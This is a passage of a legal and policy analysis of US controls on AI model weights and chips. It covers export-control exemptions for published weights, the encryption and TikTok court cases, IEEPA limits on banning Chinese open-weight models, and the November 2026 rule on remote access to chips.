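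The most unusual exclusion exempted every closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one. BIS measured power by the number of training operations, so the threshold rose whenever somebody published a model trained with more operations than any earlier published one. For example, if three closed models had been trained with 2, 4 and 9 × 10^26 operations, the publication of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 would have exempted the first two but not the third.

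| Largest published model (operations) | Closed models still under control |
|---|---|
| 0.5 × 10^26 | All three |
| 3 × 10^26 | Those trained with 4 and 9 × 10^26 |
| 5 × 10^26 | The one trained with 9 × 10^26 |
| 10 × 10^26 | None |

None of these changes would have needed an official's approval. The exclusion referred only to weights that count as published under the EAR, and that definition does not depend on the publisher's nationality. A Chinese laboratory could presumably have removed the controls on an American company's closed model by publishing a larger model of its own.

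There is a good reason to exempt closed models trained with less computation than the largest published one: refusing to export a weaker model protects very little if anyone can download a stronger one for free. But the number of training operations is a crude measure of strength. If a developer had trained a model inefficiently and published it, the rule would also have exempted smaller closed models that were better at, say, finding flaws in software. The small but capable o1-mini shows how far skill and training computation can diverge.

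### Eighteen months unenforced

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It also said it would rescind the rule, but it did not do so then.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, what legal effect the announcement had. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not completed the rulemaking needed to repeal it. It also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

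When Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, the regulations still contained an entry for the weights of very large models, but Commerce based its letter on other provisions. Reviving a rule it had publicly disowned would have been awkward, and the entry would not have helped it cut off customers who never receive weights.

The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, in an interim final rule mostly about chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091. It also removed the provision on foreign-made weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). No entry on the control list now names unpublished weights, but they probably remain subject to the EAR as technology or software, so BIS can still restrict particular exports by letter.

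### Whether posting the weights needs a licence

The exemption for published material is much older than the AI Diffusion Rule and has outlasted it. Under section 734.7(a) (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once it is made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section's examples include open libraries, conferences that the interested public can attend, and posting on a public website.

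The condition about further dissemination matters for AI because some developers offer weights for download under a licence. A licence that forbade users to pass on copies would probably fail that condition. According to the Mondaq summary, ECCN 4E091 would have excluded many open models, "depending on the terms of their license".

If BIS put weights back on the control list, a developer planning an open release could need a licence for the first upload. The weights are controlled until they are published, and putting them on a public website sends them to foreigners, which is normally an export. Section 734.7(a) exempts material that "has been made available", which the weights have not been at the moment of upload. On this reading, the exemption covers only the people who copy the weights afterwards.

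The better reading is that posting needs no licence. The regulation lists posting as one of the ways to publish, and it would be strange if the same act both took material out of the EAR and violated them. Another part of the section exempts a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or other "representation of knowledge" that an author sends to foreign editors, or to researchers doing fundamental research, intending to make it public. That exemption would be of little use if the author then needed a licence to publish. BIS also wrote a special paragraph to keep some files for 3D-printed guns under control after somebody posts them, which it would hardly have needed if posting controlled material always required a licence.

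BIS seems to have had the same understanding in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), its press release for the AI Diffusion Rule, described the control as applying to "certain closed" weights. The data-centre guidelines ended with a statement that nothing in them should be read to prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". That statement governed only the guidelines, and the word "intentional" leaves room to argue that a thief who posts stolen weights has not published them. But it suggests that BIS did not think every open release needed its permission.

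A developer might still hesitate if, the week before a planned release, BIS sent it an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to export named weights. Its lawyers could advise that publication takes the weights outside the EAR, and they would probably be right. If they were wrong, the company and its executives could face criminal charges, with up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation of ECRA. Most companies would delay the release and negotiate, as Anthropic did, so a letter might hold back an open release that BIS cannot legally forbid.

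### Two ways to narrow the exemption

The exclusion for published material is a regulation, so BIS can amend it without Congress. Under ECRA, BIS is also exempt from the usual requirement to seek public comment first. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, with public comments to come afterward. The exclusion already has two exceptions, and BIS could model an exception for weights on either one.

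Section 734.7(b) makes an exception for encryption software, which remains subject to the EAR even when published unless the source code meets the conditions in section 742.15(b). For two decades, meeting them mainly meant emailing the government the code's web address or a copy of the code. Since 2021, BIS has required the email only for code that uses non-standard cryptography. The author doesn't need approval and can send the email when publishing the code.

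A notice rule for weights would be easy to write and, because it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing, relatively safe in court. The government would learn where the weights are, and BIS could set the threshold low enough to cover smaller models that the state laws miss. But by the time an official read the email, people might have made thousands of copies. Requiring notice 30 days before publication would give BIS time to test the model, but it would also impose a waiting period on publication. If BIS could extend that period, the rule would be close to a licence requirement.

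The exception for gun files is much stricter. In January 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* moved control of many firearms from the State Department to Commerce and added section 734.7(c). That section covers files for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism), on a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. A file that is ready to insert into the machine remains subject to the EAR even after someone posts it on the internet. The law firm Wiley told clients in *Departments of State and Commerce Issue Final Rules Amending Export Regulations* that the posting itself would need a BIS licence.

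A court injunction at first kept these files under the State Department's rules. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2021), the injunction ended on 26 May 2021, when the mandate of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took effect. Commerce's section 734.7(c) then applied. The appeals court ruled on whether judges could review the transfer between departments, and did not decide whether section 734.7(c) is compatible with the First Amendment.

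The paragraph on printed guns suits weights rather well because it distinguishes a file that a machine can use directly from a drawing or explanation that a person has to interpret. Anyone may still discuss how a printed gun works, and on the same principle a developer could publish a paper about its training method but need a licence to post the weights. BIS would have to add an entry for weights to the control list and a paragraph to section 734.7 that keeps weights controlled after they are posted.

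The comparison between gun files and model weights is less convincing when it comes to use. A file for a gun receiver is useful only for making one, so controlling it stops little else. People mostly use large language models to write emails and computer code, and the same weights that might help someone attack a power company also help its staff find the security flaw first. Controlling weights would therefore stop a great deal of ordinary use to prevent a small amount of dangerous use. BIS would also need to persuade courts that Congress meant an export statute to let it decide which AI models Americans may publish, and the major questions doctrine makes that harder.

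### What the encryption cases decided

The government has tried before to require export licences for publishing something that is partly an explanation and partly a tool. In the 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a munition, and three people who had written software or websites sued.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code. A federal trial judge held that source code is speech and that the export licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could get no meaningful review in court.

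The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. Commerce relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is the case people usually cite for the idea that code is speech, but its appellate opinion binds no court. The panel ruled only on source code and left object code undecided, although Mark and Scher read the opinion as denying protection to object code.

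Philip Karn, an engineer, asked to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing source code printed in the book. The State Department allowed the book to be exported but classified the disk as a munition. In 1996 a trial judge in Washington assumed that the source code on the disk was speech but upheld the decision, because the government was regulating what the disk could do and had a substantial interest in gathering foreign intelligence. After control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, an appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether the judge was right, so *Karn* is persuasive authority at most. It is still the encryption ruling that helps the government most, because it allowed the government to regulate a text in computer-ready form differently from the same text on paper.

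Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the export rules on encryption programs because he wanted to post some on his course website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It applied intermediate scrutiny and said that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The export rules had changed in the meantime, so the court returned the case to the trial court without deciding whether they passed that test.

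*Junger* has the most authority of the three, though it leaves much unsettled. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a later case outside export law, shows how the same approach can lead a court to rule against a publisher. A magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting the program, because the order targeted what the program did.

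The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, cites these cases to argue that export controls on AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old encryption rules, though it grants that AI models "raise new questions". The cases partly support this argument. A developer can cite good authority that code does not lose protection just because a machine can run it, but the appellate rulings that still stand, *Junger* and *Corley*, protect functional code less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests.

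The *Bernstein* panel's objections to procedure may be more useful to a developer today. ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from ordinary judicial review. If BIS used it to require licences for posting weights, a court that treated the weights as speech would have much the same reasons to object as the panel did. Congress could reduce that risk by writing a clear standard for refusing a licence, a short deadline for decisions and a right to go to court.

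### Whether weights are less readable than code

The government could most easily win such a case by persuading the court that weights are not speech. Mark and Scher argue that people write, discuss and correct training algorithms much as they do other technical texts, but nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. They add that weights instruct a machine, so they resemble object code more than source code. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose lift shafts and foundations get no free-speech protection just because the building as a whole makes an impression on the city.

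They also give the obvious reply, that a language model's function is itself expressive. A lift shaft carries people, whereas weights produce text, so it may be impossible to separate the functional part from the expressive part. This reply suggests that restricting weights can burden speech, though it does not show that the weights themselves are speech. Ink and paper are not speech either, yet in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on them because it singled out the press. A developer could argue by analogy that the government wants to license weights because of the information people might get from the model.

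Readability is a doubtful test of constitutional protection. The court in *Corley* observed that a novel encoded as ones and zeros would have the same constitutional status as one in English. Specialists can also learn from weights by using software to find which parts of a network respond to which ideas. The developer's difficulty is that a person wrote the novel, whereas an automated process produced the weights, and most people who download them want to run the model, not study it. The developer's strongest claim is therefore probably on behalf of the researchers who do study weights, and the government could meet part of that claim by giving those researchers licences.

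If a court found that weights are speech, the result would depend heavily on how BIS chose which models to control. A threshold based on the number of training operations does not depend on the content of a model's output, so a court would probably treat it as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. But such a threshold identifies dangerous models poorly, since it covers many large, harmless models and misses small, dangerous ones. A rule based on tested abilities would identify them better. If the tested ability were breaking into computers unaided, the government could compare the rule to the order in *Corley*, which concerned what a program does. If it were explaining how to make a pathogen, the rule would start to look like a regulation of the content of answers, and strict scrutiny might follow.

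BIS would also have to show that the control achieves something. The logic behind ECCN 4E091 would help it in court, because if a rule restricted only models stronger than any already published, challengers could not argue that it protected capabilities everyone already has. Such a rule would also tie American policy to foreign releases, since each stronger model published abroad would raise the level at which an American developer needed a licence.

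Even a control that survived all this would restrict a developer only before publication, and only from sharing the weights with foreigners. The developer could still give the weights to any number of Americans if it checked who they were. An export licence requirement also would not stop Americans from downloading a model posted by a Chinese laboratory, because that is an import.

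## Emergency economic powers and foreign open-weight models: the TikTok rulings

Export law governs what leaves the United States, so the government needs another power to keep a Chinese model out. The obvious candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the President restrict dealings in foreign property after declaring a national emergency. President Trump used it in 2020 against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and judges blocked him. In 2024 Congress passed a statute against the same app, and the Supreme Court upheld it. These outcomes are a fair guide to whether the government could keep Americans from obtaining a dangerous open-weight model.

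### Two Chinese models and the measured lag

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) recount in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. GLM-5.2's MIT licence lets anyone run, change and resell the model. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July under a stricter licence. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

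American companies already rely on foreign open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a congressional report on how that reliance developed. It cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to different models, showing that 60 per cent of the service's American traffic in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text.

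In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, the most recent official estimate of the gap in months. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, which National Law Review describes as about six months older. Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard, but a joint British and American test found its cyber skills significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

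If the six-month figure held for hacking, then by about the end of 2026 anyone could download a model with hacking skills like those that alarmed Commerce in June. The K3 result suggests it would take longer. But the Chinese models also refuse less often. According to Just Security, a DeepSeek model refused none of CAISI's requests for help with cyberattacks and internet fraud, while similar American models refused almost all of them. A weaker model that always helps may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that usually refuses.

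### What IEEPA permits and exempts

The President must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He may then block or regulate transactions in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. IEEPA is therefore a poor fit for a San Francisco company selling its own model to a customer in Chicago. (It is also the basis for a proposal to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers.)

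Since 1977 the Act has barred the President from regulating personal communications that transfer nothing of value. In 1988 the Berman Amendment added an exemption for imports and exports of "informational materials", after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries and restricted how Americans could pay for such material from Cuba. In 1994 Congress extended the protection to any format or medium and added CD-ROMs to the list of examples. The President may not regulate any of this "directly or indirectly". The Berman Amendment allows some national-security controls, but only on exports, so they would not help against a model arriving from China.

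### Why judges blocked the 2020 orders

In August 2020 Trump declared that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, could pass Americans' data to the Chinese government and spread its propaganda. The Commerce Department then banned five kinds of business dealings with TikTok, including offering the app in app stores, hosting it and using its code in other American software. The bans did not prohibit users from exchanging videos, but they would have made the app stop working.

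Three people who earned money from their TikTok videos sued, and in *Marland v. Trump* (2020) the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania held that the videos were informational materials, much like films. Commerce said it was regulating only transactions between businesses. The judge answered that Congress had added the word "indirectly" to stop this kind of argument, and that the ban would in effect cut off more than 100 million Americans from TikTok. When the government warned that such a ruling would create an "IEEPA-free zone", she replied that Congress had already created one.

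TikTok's own case, *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), produced the same result by a different test. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia looked at the government's goal and held that the President may burden information incidentally while pursuing something else, but may not deliberately control it by indirect means. Commerce's own memorandum had named stopping propaganda and the flow of users' text, images and video to China as goals. The judge also found no exception for cyber-espionage, according to Hogan Lovells' *Court rulings reinforce limitations on sweeping executive orders based on IEEPA*. The law firm Wiley's *Another Court Loss for President's TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future* adds that Commerce had probably broken administrative law by failing to consider milder measures.

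The two tests could lead to different rulings on an AI model. Suppose officials barred companies from hosting a model and cited only its usefulness in cyberattacks. The Washington judge might accept that the officials were not trying to control information. The Pennsylvania judge would ask only whether Americans lost access to informational materials.

According to ASIL's *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, the government argued on appeal that it had sought to protect data such as location and browsing history, and that users could post the same videos elsewhere. President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021, before either appeals court had ruled, so both decisions are preliminary rulings by trial judges that no other court has to follow. They do show that a challenger gets a better hearing under IEEPA than under export law, because the Pennsylvania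 court reviewed Commerce's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, from which Congress has exempted export controls.

### Why the 2024 statute survived

The Berman Amendment limits the President but not Congress. In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless ByteDance sold it by 19 January 2025. The Act set no penalty for users.

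The Supreme Court upheld the Act without dissent in *TikTok v. Garland*, two days before the deadline. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It treated the Act as content-neutral because the restriction depended on a foreign adversary's control of the app, and because Congress was concerned that China could collect sensitive data on 170 million Americans, a reason unrelated to what the videos said. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which the Act passed. It found that protecting the data was an important interest and that the remedy fitted it reasonably well, since TikTok could continue under another owner.

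The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what users saw. The Court did not rely on that argument, which would have brought the content of speech into the case. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but still doubted that the Act was content-neutral.

The justices also deferred considerably to the government. They accepted its prediction that China might exploit the data and did not require proof that China had already done so. The Pennsylvania court deferred less in 2020, and counted officials' hypothetical descriptions of the threat against the government. The courts differed partly because Congress had since studied the danger and passed a law, whereas in 2020 the President had acted against limits set by Congress. The Court also called its decision narrow and tied it to TikTok's size, its foreign control and the amount of data it gathered.

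### What the tariff ruling means for IEEPA

In February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The Act lets the President "regulate" importation, and the majority did not think that included a power to tax. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues also relied on the major questions doctrine, but the other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

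*Learning Resources* does little to protect a Chinese model from a ban, because the Act expressly allows the President to prohibit transactions. The dissenters complained that he could still block an import completely but could not charge even a dollar to let it in. The ruling would matter more if officials interpreted the Act's words about foreign property very broadly. Loosely speaking, an American laboratory with foreign shareholders is property in which foreigners have an interest. If a President used that interest to regulate the laboratory's sales to Americans, he would be claiming a very large power from a few general words, and after the ruling a court would probably want clearer authorization from Congress.

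### The ICTS rules

The Commerce Department could act against a Chinese model without a new emergency declaration. In May 2019 Trump declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' role in American communications technology, and Commerce built a permanent programme on it. Its rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS) let it forbid or attach conditions to transactions in technology from companies that a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, controls or has jurisdiction over. The first version of the rules, from 2021, listed artificial intelligence among the technologies covered.

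Just Security identifies two ways to apply the rules to models. The first is an order against one company, such as Moonshot. Commerce issued a similar order in June 2024, when it banned Kaspersky's antivirus products because Russian law could force the company to cooperate with the intelligence services. The second is a rule covering models above a tested level of risk, similar to Commerce's January 2025 ban on certain technology for internet-connected cars from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The Kaspersky ban is the closer comparison, since Kaspersky's customers also downloaded software from abroad. Commerce banned sales and updates but did not penalise people who kept using the copies they had.

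Commerce appears never to have used the rules against an AI model. In the summer of 2025 it circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open-source models, but officials who wanted less regulation killed them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). As of mid-November 2026 the administration was still looking for ways to discourage Chinese AI without new restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

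The ICTS programme rests on IEEPA, so the Berman Amendment applies to it as well. The amendment posed little difficulty when the programme was used against antivirus software, which people install for what it does to their computers. A language model produces text, so a challenger would have a stronger argument that the amendment's exemption for informational materials covers the model.

### Whether weights are informational materials

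The text of the exemption helps the challenger because it covers "any information", whatever the format, and a file of numbers fits those words at least as well as a CD-ROM does. However, according to the congressional report on the 1994 change, the purpose was to protect information covered by the First Amendment, which again raises the unsettled question of whether weights are speech. A judge who agreed with Mark and Scher that weights work more like a machine could treat them like Kaspersky's software, which fell outside the exemption.

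In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), an appeals court considered the case of a chemical engineer who had marketed software to Iranian organisations. The Pennsylvania court explained that this decision lets the government regulate material made to order for one buyer, but not material that a producer distributes in the same form to everyone. Published weights are the same file for everyone who downloads them, whereas an answer to a prompt is made for one user. The exemption may therefore protect downloaded models, which nobody can recall, better than hosted services that a provider can switch off.

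### Serving, hosting and downloading a Chinese model

A ban would have its best chance of surviving a court challenge if it targeted services that send Americans' prompts to computers in China. The user's data crosses the border, as it did with TikTok, and the service generates each answer on request. The exemption for personal communications offers little protection, since the user is writing to a machine and often paying the company that runs it.

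An American cloud provider that runs Kimi K3 on its own computers and sells access to it is a harder case. If the provider is large, Moonshot's licence requires it to have an agreement with Moonshot, which gives the government the foreign interest required under IEEPA. Commerce could try to forbid the agreement. But if the weights are informational materials, that would be much like the old limits on paying for Cuban publications, which Congress wrote the Berman Amendment to end. A provider running GLM-5.2 needs no agreement with Z.ai and owes it nothing, so the government would have to argue that Z.ai keeps an interest in every copy, perhaps through copyright, even after letting anyone use and resell the model.

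Other companies host a Chinese model for their own business. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. A company that runs the weights on American computers does not have to send any data to China, so the data argument mostly does not apply. An ICTS rule could still forbid the use, but its drafters would have to decide how much extra training a Chinese model needs before it counts as American.

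A ban on downloading would be the weakest restriction legally and the hardest to enforce. Someone who downloads a model pays nothing, signs nothing and receives the same file as everyone else. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that made the Post Office hold communist propaganda from abroad, including the Chinese magazine *Peking Review*, until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court held that having to ask an official for the material burdened the addressee's First Amendment rights. A rule that made Americans register before downloading GLM-5.2 would be rather like the card requirement, and a complete ban would go further.

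*Lamont* does not settle the matter, because it concerned a magazine, which is plainly speech. TikTok creators similarly argued in *Firebaugh v. Garland SCOTUS Injunction Application* (2024) that Americans have traditionally been free to speak and listen even when a foreign adversary is involved. They lost, but the law they challenged was about data collection and regulated app stores and hosts. A download ban would restrict the people downloading the model, and the government could not point to any data leaving the country. Commerce could instead order American sites to take the files down, but people could get them from sites abroad, and copies already downloaded would keep working.

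### What a new statute would need

Congress could avoid the Berman Amendment's limits by passing a new law, as it did with TikTok. The 2024 Act would not be enough as written, because it covers only apps and websites that a foreign-controlled company operates and, except for ByteDance's, only those where users share content with one another. When someone else runs a copy of GLM-5.2 on a server in Ohio, Z.ai does not operate it.

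A new statute would also need a new justification. CAISI has found that Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions, but a ban for that reason would be content-based and invite strict scrutiny. Security flaws would be a safer justification. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write severely insecure code when prompts mentioned topics sensitive to the Party. A rule about insecure code concerns what a program does, so a court would be more likely to apply intermediate scrutiny. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution nevertheless thinks an outright ban could conflict with the First Amendment, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

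A model's country of origin is a poor test of whether it will help criminals hack. A ban on Chinese models would not cover an American open-weight model with the same capabilities and no better safeguards. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes instead that every capable model, foreign or domestic, pass safety tests before entering the American market. This fits the danger better, but it amounts to licensing model releases, which raises the problem of prior restraint.

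### Pressure short of a ban

So far the US government has mostly restricted what its own agencies use. An order that the Department of Homeland Security made public in October 2026 requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products developed with them, from their systems (Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*). It does not restrict private use. Officials have also discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. That requirement would carry less legal risk than a ban because it would only make companies state a plain fact.

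The Commerce Department has also considered adding more Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, but the list only restricts what Americans may send to a company. Z.ai has been listed since January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu, and Americans can still download its GLM-5.2 model. Listing may still deter companies from using a laboratory's models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would create enough regulatory risk to make regulated businesses back off. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, he warned that scaring the largest cloud companies would drive start-ups to "sketchier providers".

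Beijing may restrict Chinese open-weight models before Washington does. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on models that meet certain thresholds, including 10^26 training operations or two trillion parameters (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the parameter threshold. It is unclear what would count as exporting a model, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If publishing weights counted, Beijing could stop the next open release, though not the spread of K3 copies already in circulation. The draft would not restrict access through websites and apps. If Beijing did stop open releases, Americans would therefore reach the newest Chinese models mainly through services run from China, which are what Congress has the most room to ban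 after *TikTok v. Garland*.

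## Customer checks for chips and cloud computing: the November 2026 rule

Training a large Chinese open-weight model takes thousands of chips. American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best of these chips, but they have been able to rent them in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). In November 2026 BIS issued a rule against large rentals of this kind. The rule requires chip suppliers to find out who uses the data centres they supply.

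Banks call such inquiries "know your customer" (KYC) checks. These checks could also help fill a gap in the state safety laws, which rely on developers to disclose their own training runs. A company that sells or rents out chips could tell the government about a run that the developer had not disclosed. But the November rule covers only data centres abroad, and American law does not yet require KYC checks on American customers.

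### What needs a licence

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which means that it applies while BIS collects public comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

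Its main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives certain companies more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of two dozen countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese.

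According to Holland & Knight, BIS's explanation also extends the rule to a customer from any other country that trains models for a listed company, takes part in training them or supplies that company with models. Read literally, this could affect an American developer that rents computing power in Norway and sells access to its model in China.

A data centre operator needs a licence from BIS before it starts renting more than the threshold amount to listed companies, even if it did not import the chips. An operator that was already doing so when the rule took effect has 90 days to get one. BIS decides these applications case by case, whereas it presumes that it will refuse most direct sales to China.

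Computing used only for product and content recommendations is exempt if the supplier files a report. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS's explanation gives operators of such systems only 90 days before they need a licence, which seems to contradict the exemption.

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the recipient plans to do with them. BIS sees a high risk that chips sent to these countries will end up with prohibited users. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among preapproved companies, but WilmerHale and Katten list only the five countries.

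Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need this second licence, as long as the supplier reports to BIS every month. According to The National Law Review (2026), each report must name the parties, their parent companies and any further end users, and give the product, quantity and computing power. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without a licence. But WilmerHale notes that the data-centre provision has no exception for American operators, so the same company would need a licence to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese customer there.

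### How a supplier finds out who the customers are

Suppose a server manufacturer in Taiwan has an order from a data centre in Malaysia. The manufacturer must ask what checks the data centre makes on its customers, including whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. It must keep the answers and be able to show them to BIS. If no licence is needed, it must still warn the data centre that a later change in customers could require one.

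If the data centre replies that its customer list is confidential, BIS presumes that the manufacturer knows of a prohibited use, and the manufacturer cannot ship the servers without a licence unless it resolves the doubt. Claiming ignorance would be risky even without the presumption. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability.

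This lets BIS get information from foreign companies that it would have trouble questioning directly. A data centre that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to answer. But the supplier mostly learns what the data centre has chosen to find out, and a front company with plausible owners could satisfy both the data centre and the supplier. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, but Nvidia didn't put the company on its "no sell" list until June 2025.

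BIS can also pressure governments. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

### How much computing the threshold allows

TPP stands for total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. It is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

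Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPPs, so about 758 H100s reach the 12 million threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of 750. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold.

Dividing 12 million by 16 gives this much computing a theoretical peak of 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second at 16 bits. Real training runs do not reach that peak, and 40 per cent of it is a reasonable assumption. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a training run could therefore perform 7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 2.3 × 10^24, operations. That is about a fortieth of the 10^26 operations at which the California law begins to apply.

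| H100 chips | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 758 (the November rule's threshold) | 2.3 × 10^24 | 10.6 years |
| 1,700 (the 2025 low-volume exception) | 5.2 × 10^24 | 4.7 years |
| 32,500 | 10^26 | 90 days |

The middle row is for comparison with the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) puts that rule's exception for small orders at 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year. That figure limited the chips a recipient could receive, whereas the new figure limits the computing power that listed companies can use.

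The new threshold is far too low for training a frontier model, but it still allows useful work. According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report, training its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. At that rate, 758 chips could do the same work in about five months. A Chinese laboratory could therefore stay within the limit and still train a model that would have been among the best open ones two years ago.

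A laboratory might try to get more chips by renting 700 at each of ten sites. BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share their resources and workloads as one system, so this would not work for a single training run spread across all ten. It might work for separate jobs, such as running experiments or generating artificial training data.

The law firms also describe the total differently. WilmerHale says BIS adds up the access of all listed companies at a data centre, while Katten advises operators to track each customer group against the threshold. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at the same data centre, it exceeds the threshold on the first reading but not on the second.

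### Whether renting out a chip is an export

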